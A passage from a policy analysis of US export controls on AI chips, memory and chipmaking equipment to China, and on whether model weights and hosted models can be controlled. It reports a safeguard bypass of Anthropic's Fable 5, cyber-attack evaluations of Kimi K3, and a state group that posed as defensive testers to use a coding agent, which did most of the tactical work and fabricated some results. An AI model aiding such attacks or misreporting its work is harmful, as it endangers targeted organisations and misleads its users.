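The United States still needed help from the Dutch government, and from Japan, because Japanese companies make older lithography machines and much of the other equipment in a chip factory. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In early 2023 both governments agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The three countries coordinated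 these controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Russia could not block them.

The DUV rules came late, when Chinese factories already had many of these machines and could keep using them. A factory can print finer details than a single exposure allows by exposing one layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, a method called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the factory makes fewer good chips and each one costs more.

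Huawei's phones are an unusually well-dated example of delay. The company, which is also China's leading designer of AI chips, launched its Kirin 9000 phone chip in 2020, then lost its foreign chip supply under earlier American restrictions aimed at the company itself. Phones with new Kirin chips did not return until August 2023, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If Huawei would otherwise have launched a successor in 2021, it lost about two years. The 2023 chip also used a less advanced process. China's SMIC made it on a 7-nanometre process with DUV machines, while Taiwan's TSMC had made the 2020 chip on a 5-nanometre process.

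### What SMIC can make now

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20 percent and China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) reports on a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3. The teardown found continued progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency compared with foreign chips.

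SMIC does not publish its yields (the share of chips that work), but Huawei's designs give a hint. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, since many of the older pieces came from TSMC and SMIC will have to make most of the new ones. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of pieces with none is

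Yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the piece. With an invented defect rate of 0.2, the larger piece has a yield of 26 percent and the smaller one 45 percent. The same wafer therefore gives about 70 percent more working silicon when Huawei cuts it into smaller pieces, but each piece does less.

Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company says the technique raised the transistor density of its Kirin 9050 phone chips, now in mass production, by 53.5 percent. If that gain applies to N+3, its density would be about 173 million transistors per square millimetre, still below TSMC's single-layer figure. AI chips are larger and run hotter, and Huawei does not plan to use the technique in them until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack circuits in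 2028, using a much denser process.

Reports of SMIC's financial success are weak evidence on whether the controls have delayed Chinese chipmaking or AI models. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* describes record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the growth SMIC highlighted was in power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes. The article also presents a new Chinese lithography machine as a sign that the gap is closing, but the machine is a "dry" model, which is simpler than the immersion DUV machines SMIC needs for 7-nanometre chips.

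### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI compared Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's B300, and estimated how many chips each company would produce that year. The prices are approximate, and the last column is calculated by division. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed of the chip | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.8 times |
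| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 2 times |
| Price | About $20,000 | About $40,000 | – |
| Peak speed per $1,000 | 0.10 petaflops | 0.34 petaflops | 3.4 times |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are slower, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent. But memory bandwidth often matters more than peak speed when a finished model is answering users, and Huawei offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia.

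The Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, was probably faster. Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes 430,000 910Cs, and it adds up only if each is worth about 0.8 of an H100. Huawei therefore seems to have lost some raw performance by moving from partly Taiwanese to Chinese silicon, though the new chip handles the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers increasingly use.

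Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Data crossing Huawei's system passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge the system's performance.

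Software is another weakness, which equipment controls did not directly cause. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI forecast that Huawei will release a chip close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 itself. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, but they expect the ratio between the two companies' best chips to grow to about 17.5 by 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving so fast. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that in September 2026 Huawei moved its next chip forward by three quarters, to the start of 2027.

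The controls probably caused a delay of less than four years. Huawei was already well behind Nvidia when it could still get chips from TSMC, and its software would have needed time to mature anyway.

### The memory bottleneck

Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States earn almost all HBM revenue worldwide. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and the HBM shortage has since become the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output.

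Before the rule took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million memory stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei relied heavily on that supply in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. It estimates where the memory for that year's 1.5 million chips came from.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
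| Remaining Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depended on foreign HBM, and half used no HBM. Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 for the slower memory. This version handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, because that stage moves less data per calculation.

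CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. In October 2026 it was preparing limited production of HBM3E, the type that earned most HBM revenue that year. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to make about 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one that works. One person familiar with the tests said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

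CXMT started producing HBM3E about two years after the Korean companies began selling it in 2024, and people familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

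The controls are closely connected to the delay in memory. Without the 2024 rule, Huawei could have ordered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korea as Nvidia does, although a worldwide shortage and Nvidia's much larger orders would have kept it from getting everything it wanted. Instead, it has to wait for CXMT or pay smugglers several times the normal price.

Epoch AI expects the main constraint on Huawei to shift from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) toward how much computing its chips do per gigabyte of it. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the per-gigabyte gap to grow to 9 times, leaving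 a total gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply, an implausibly large amount, its 2028 output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These forecasts rest on outside estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Late equipment deliveries could slow that growth, and better yields could speed it up. Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case with much more Chinese memory. That is about 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

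### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of an implied world total of about 20 million. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The table adds the central estimates from the previous section.

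| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China or bought legally | About 1.05 million | Just over 5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | About 1.7 million | 9% |
| Plus rented chips | 2.4–2.7 million | 12–14% |

More than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies therefore came through channels that the United States was trying to close. The last row slightly overstates that share, because the rental estimates run into spring 2026.

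An older estimate from Epoch AI gave China 15 percent of the total performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and the United States about three-quarters. That estimate counts clusters by location, whereas the later one counts chips by owner, so the difference between them is not evidence that China's share fell from 15 to 5 percent.

China looks much closer to self-sufficiency when measured by the number of chips shipped. In the first half of 2026, suppliers shipped about 2 million AI chips to Chinese customers, according to figures from the research company IDC reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

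IDC's figure for Nvidia is puzzling because Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* says that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in those months, and that its chief executive put its market share at zero in May. IDC may have included resold chips or products that others leave out. The same article reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 percent of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026. This looks too high on IDC's broader count, since Nvidia would still have had about 17 percent of the year's sales if it had sold nothing in the second half and the market had stayed the same size.

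Chinese companies can still be short of chips even as domestic chipmakers gain market share. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but admits that Huawei cannot meet demand there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei has some reason to advertise strong demand, but it and three other Chinese chipmakers have also raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent. They did so largely because memory became more expensive, but customers would resist such increases if they had good alternatives. Many AI developers still choose American chips when they can get them.

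### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. A week later the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

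In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

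| Simulated network attack | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate its success rate.

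In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier. If that simulation was about as hard as the 32-step one, Kimi K3 could do in July roughly what the best public models could do by early 2026, a lag of about four to six months. The lag could be longer, because "more than half" might mean well over 17 steps. The estimate also applies only to cyber attacks, and the gap between models can be much smaller on some tasks than on others.

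Other comparisons measure the gap in test scores, which is harder to convert into time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, while American controls were getting stricter. A gap of 2 percent could still take a long time to close if the last improvements are the hardest, and a test on which both models score close to the maximum will hide any remaining difference.

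### Why the lag is not the delay

Moonshot's five-month lag behind its American rivals does not measure how long the controls delayed it, because nobody knows where it would have been with unlimited chips. If it would have been a month ahead, the controls delayed it by six months.

Kimi K3 is also a poor test of what the controls can do when they work, because Moonshot appears to have trained it on rented American chips. If so, the model shows how well Chinese researchers do with American chips. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be a better test.

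The lag is shorter than the shortage of computing power would suggest. The five American companies had at least five times as much computing power as all Chinese companies together. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a five- or sixfold shortfall would produce a lag of about a year and a half under the formula in the earlier section on the spread of technology. National totals may be the wrong measure, since a model depends most on the largest cluster its developer can use. Chinese developers may also spread their chips over fewer projects, use them more efficiently or learn from American models.

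Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so people often treat the gap between the two groups as a gap between countries. But this can overstate China's lag if a Chinese company keeps its best model to itself, or understate it if an American company tests a model for months before releasing it.

A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve with a finished model. Releasing the weights partly solves this, because users run the model on their own chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that many small and medium-sized American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models, mainly because they are cheap.

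### Time bought, or an industry built?

Critics of the controls say that they gave China's chipmakers a protected home market. A *GT Voice* editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues that years of restrictions sped up the creation of an AI industry that can advance without American technology. The newspaper has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its policy has failed, but some evidence supports the claim. Huawei nearly doubled its output of AI chips in 2026. After the United States banned the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials pushed companies to buy Chinese chips, and kept pushing after it lifted the ban. When Nvidia began shipping small batches of the more powerful H200 to China, the sales brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. Xu argues that Chinese chips are weaker but that customers can count on getting them.

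Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that American rules once left a 23.6-fold gap between the fastest chip Nvidia sold in the United States and the fastest it could export to restricted countries, and that approval of the H200 cut this to 3.54-fold. They doubt that either gap would last, citing Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which did not stop rivals in America and Europe from acquiring the technology. The example shows that technology eventually spreads, but not how many years the ban gained Britain.

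Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have subsidised it whatever the United States did. The AI boom would also have brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. On this view, the controls mainly deprived those chipmakers of equipment. Epoch AI finds that the equipment rules have made it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that leading AI developers need.

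Both sides can be right, because chip and equipment controls work differently. A ban on Nvidia chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, which gives it money and experience. It may also improve Huawei's software, because developers with no alternative will find its faults and help fix them. A ban on lithography machines and HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. The chip controls probably encouraged domestic production, but the equipment and memory controls seem to have held it back more so far. After 2030, when China may have its own EUV machines and plenty of memory, the encouragement could matter more.

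The cost to American companies has probably been modest so far. Nvidia has lost most of the large Chinese market, partly because China itself has discouraged imports. But AI chips are scarce worldwide, so Nvidia can sell much of the same capacity elsewhere. The cost will rise if supply catches up with demand, or if Huawei starts exporting chips in large numbers. Xu says Huawei is supplying only a few foreign customers for now.

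Statistical studies could distinguish between the two views better than totals can. A study could compare Chinese companies that lost access to American technology on a known date with similar companies that kept it, and follow their patents, products and sales for several years. If the restricted companies pulled ahead, that would support the view that the controls spur Chinese companies on. The comparison would have to allow for subsidies, because the Chinese government tends to help the companies that the United States restricts, and for selection, because Washington picks the most promising companies, which might have grown fastest anyway. A similar comparison of American suppliers with and without newly restricted Chinese customers could measure how much the controls reduced their revenue and research.

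CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest maker of conventional memory, while its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) remains years behind. If restrictions mainly spurred progress, CXMT should have advanced fastest in HBM, which China can no longer buy abroad. But HBM is also harder to make, and CXMT started on it later, so the restrictions explain only part of the difference.

Two events in 2027 should provide better evidence of how much the controls have delayed China. Huawei will have used up its stockpile of foreign memory, so its output will show how much Chinese suppliers can support. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips. If V5 arrives on time and performs about as well as models trained on Blackwell chips, the controls will have delayed Chinese AI by less than the hardware gap implies. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia chips, as it did with R2, Chinese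 developers' access to American chips will look more important.

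## Can model weights be controlled in the same way?

Model weights are the learned numbers in an AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and chips. While a company keeps them on guarded servers, they are in some ways easier to control than chips, because customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. Once a copy is public, export controls can do almost nothing about it. The United States has never enforced a control on weights themselves, but for eighteen days in June 2026 it required a licence before foreigners could use two American models.

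### A chip, a file and an account

| | AI chip | Weights file | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | A share of the host's computing power |
| Visibility at a border | Customs officers can open the crate | None if it travels over a network | None, but the host can log every request |
| Holders | Thousands of owners and resellers | A few companies, or anyone after publication | The host alone |
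| Further supply | Electricity, repairs and replacements | Chips to run it | The host, for every answer |
| Undoing a transfer | Officials may find and seize the chip | Practically impossible | The host closes the account |

Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that British and American testers examined in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, small enough to fit on one large hard drive or to send abroad in a little over six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. By contrast, the smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s described earlier was large enough to prompt an inspection by Nvidia staff.

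Large model weights are slow to steal over a network that limits outgoing traffic. If a thief can send out only one gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm, copying 2.8 terabytes takes nearly eight years. The American AI developer Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic for this reason. Such limits do not stop an employee who can carry out the weights on a drive.

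Anyone who obtains the weights also needs chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2.8-terabyte model needs at least 35 of them to hold one copy. Chip controls therefore limit how many copies a country can run. But smugglers have brought China hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so obtaining 35 is a low barrier for a government.

Meta's experience in 2023 shows how quickly a restricted file can leak. That February, it shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but it could not reach the people who had already downloaded it.

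### What the law covers

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, roughly 300 times the computing used for GPT-3. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026, according to The Legal 500. The Wassenaar control lists have no entry for model weights.

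Even under the 2025 rule, open-weight models needed no licence. American regulations exclude most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Wassenaar's lists similarly exclude anything "in the public domain". The practical reason for leaving open models out, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file after its worldwide release.

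Because of this exclusion, a company would have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send its weights to one Chinese customer, but not to post them for everyone. The rule also allowed for foreign availability in advance by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, so a Chinese developer could have narrowed the American control by publishing a better model. The threshold would also have become outdated, since better algorithms keep reducing the operations needed for a given performance.

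### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it for cyber defence.

Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

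Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

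In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore became available again first, presumably because the government knew who its users were.

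Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, which Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times).

Informal control lasted longer than the licence requirement. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other domestic and foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and that OpenAI complied.

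### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much the workaround unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* presents the administration's version, in which the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and the company dismissed officials' concerns. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model.

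A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and said the flaws it had exposed were minor and already known.

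Anthropic later tested other models on the same task. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

If those tests are right, foreigners could get this particular ability elsewhere, so Fable 5 failed the foreign availability test for it and blocking the model did not deny it to them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its tests covered only the flaws in the Amazon report, so they could not rule out a more serious bypass. The argument also does not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

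Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless officials were more worried about the remaining gaps than about the safeguards' average strength.

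Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters did not need their approval.

### Was using the model an export?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. He thinks weights fit most easily under export law. But customers never received them, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. An answer that helps someone attack a network might count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer.

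The government's case looks weakest on use of the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency did not treat remote use of software as an export when no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

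American law treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a customer who types a question and reads the reply sees neither the weights nor the source code, so nothing has been released. The government could answer that enough replies would let a rival train a copy. But the release rule expressly excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

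The order's stated grounds also did not match its scope. Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order also covered Canadians and Britons. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power is broader, but it does not settle whether use counts as an export.

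Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the point. The remote-access rule for chips that BIS issued in November largely avoids the point by attaching the licence requirement to shipments of hardware. An American company that runs its own model on servers in the United States makes no comparable shipment.

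### What eighteen days of control achieved

The suspension delayed an attacker who relied on Fable 5 by less than three weeks. Anthropic used the time to train a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. The filter probably mattered more than the suspension. A company that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, which the maker of a smuggled chip or a downloaded model cannot do.

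R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown partly contradicts this, since the host's computers were such a chokepoint. But they could not distinguish Americans from foreigners, so a rule aimed at foreigners blocked everyone. Checking customers' identities in advance would allow a narrower control, with some loss of privacy and convenience, but a determined buyer could still use someone else's account.

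The order also hurt cyber defenders in partner countries, whom it was presumably meant to protect. They lost access to Mythos 5, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve.

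*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese developer promoted its own model as carrying no export-control risk. The paper treats these releases as responses to the ban, but Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so the ban changed at most the timing and the advertising.

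They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before the ban, and low prices probably explain a good deal of it. Still, the ban gives foreign companies a concrete reason to worry about American suppliers.

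### The encryption precedent

In the early 1990s the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software, which, like model weights, can be copied for free. It treated the software as a munition, and American companies could generally export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on about a hundred computers.

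US export controls on encryption didn't stop anyone willing to look for an alternative. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

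For ordinary users, the delay was longer. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so for much of the decade foreigners had weak protection by default. The controls therefore held back mainly people who were not trying to evade them. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a CSIS column by William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the later 1990s, lists encryption among several technologies for which strict American controls pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives.

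Published weights closely resemble PGP because one copy is enough for them to spread, the law exempts publication, and foreign developers offer substitutes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also resemble the browsers with weak and strong encryption, since they were a restricted and a less restricted version of the same product.

Closed models are easier to control than encryption software was. A good programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, but training a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips, which are themselves under export control. An encryption program also had to run on the user's own machine, so its maker lost control of it once it was sold, whereas Anthropic kept Fable 5 on servers and could switch it off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly describes American control as strongest while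 an American company hosts the model and weakest after its capabilities have spread.

### Theft, imitation and open release

A target state can get around export controls on model weights by stealing the weights, training its own model on a better model's outputs, or using a capable model that someone else has published.

A government that steals a model's weights gets the complete model. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, and judged that companies could not yet defend against the most capable governments. There is less public evidence of thefts. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he had copied more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described computer systems for AI rather than the weights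 of a model, but the case shows that an insider can take a lot before anyone notices. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The imitator never sees the weights and still needs chips and engineers, but it can save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match. The host therefore has to recognise patterns across many accounts. Nobody outside the three companies knows how much the answers improved their models.

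Independent release is the hardest of the three to stop, because it breaks no American rule. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's full weights by 27 July 2026, four days after British and American testers published their assessment of the model. The testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks, but neither government could order a Chinese company to wait. Stronger safeguards would not have solved the problem, since people who have the weights can remove safeguards by retraining the model.

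Someone who wants to misuse a closed model may not need any of these routes. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group had presented the work to the model as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although only a few intrusions succeeded and the attackers had to check the model's results because some were fabricated. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent this, but it let Anthropic see the activity, which it could not have done if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

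### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for restricting advanced models. They compare dangerous AI capabilities with the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which governments have long tried to keep from terrorists and rogue states. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard their weights against theft, and models to have safeguards against misuse. They rely mainly on deterrence to restrain rival great powers, so a Chinese theft of weights would not by itself defeat their plan. A public release would defeat it by letting terrorists download the weights.

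Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect controls on model weights to fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also argue that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one leak or failure could do more harm. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack, for example by improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

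Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, takes a position between these in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, but points out that they appear first in a few expensive models. She calls the interval before cheap copies arrive an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Controls on weights might lengthen the buffer a little, but she argues that it exists without them because the first version of a capability costs so much to develop.

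The value of a longer buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous capability normally reaches open models after five months, and that controls extend this to eight. An organisation that needs seven months to repair its systems would now finish in time. One that needs three months would have been ready anyway, and one that needs a year would still be exposed, though for a shorter period. Open-weight models seem to be only months behind closed ones in cyber attacks, which leaves little time for slow institutions such as hospitals and power companies.

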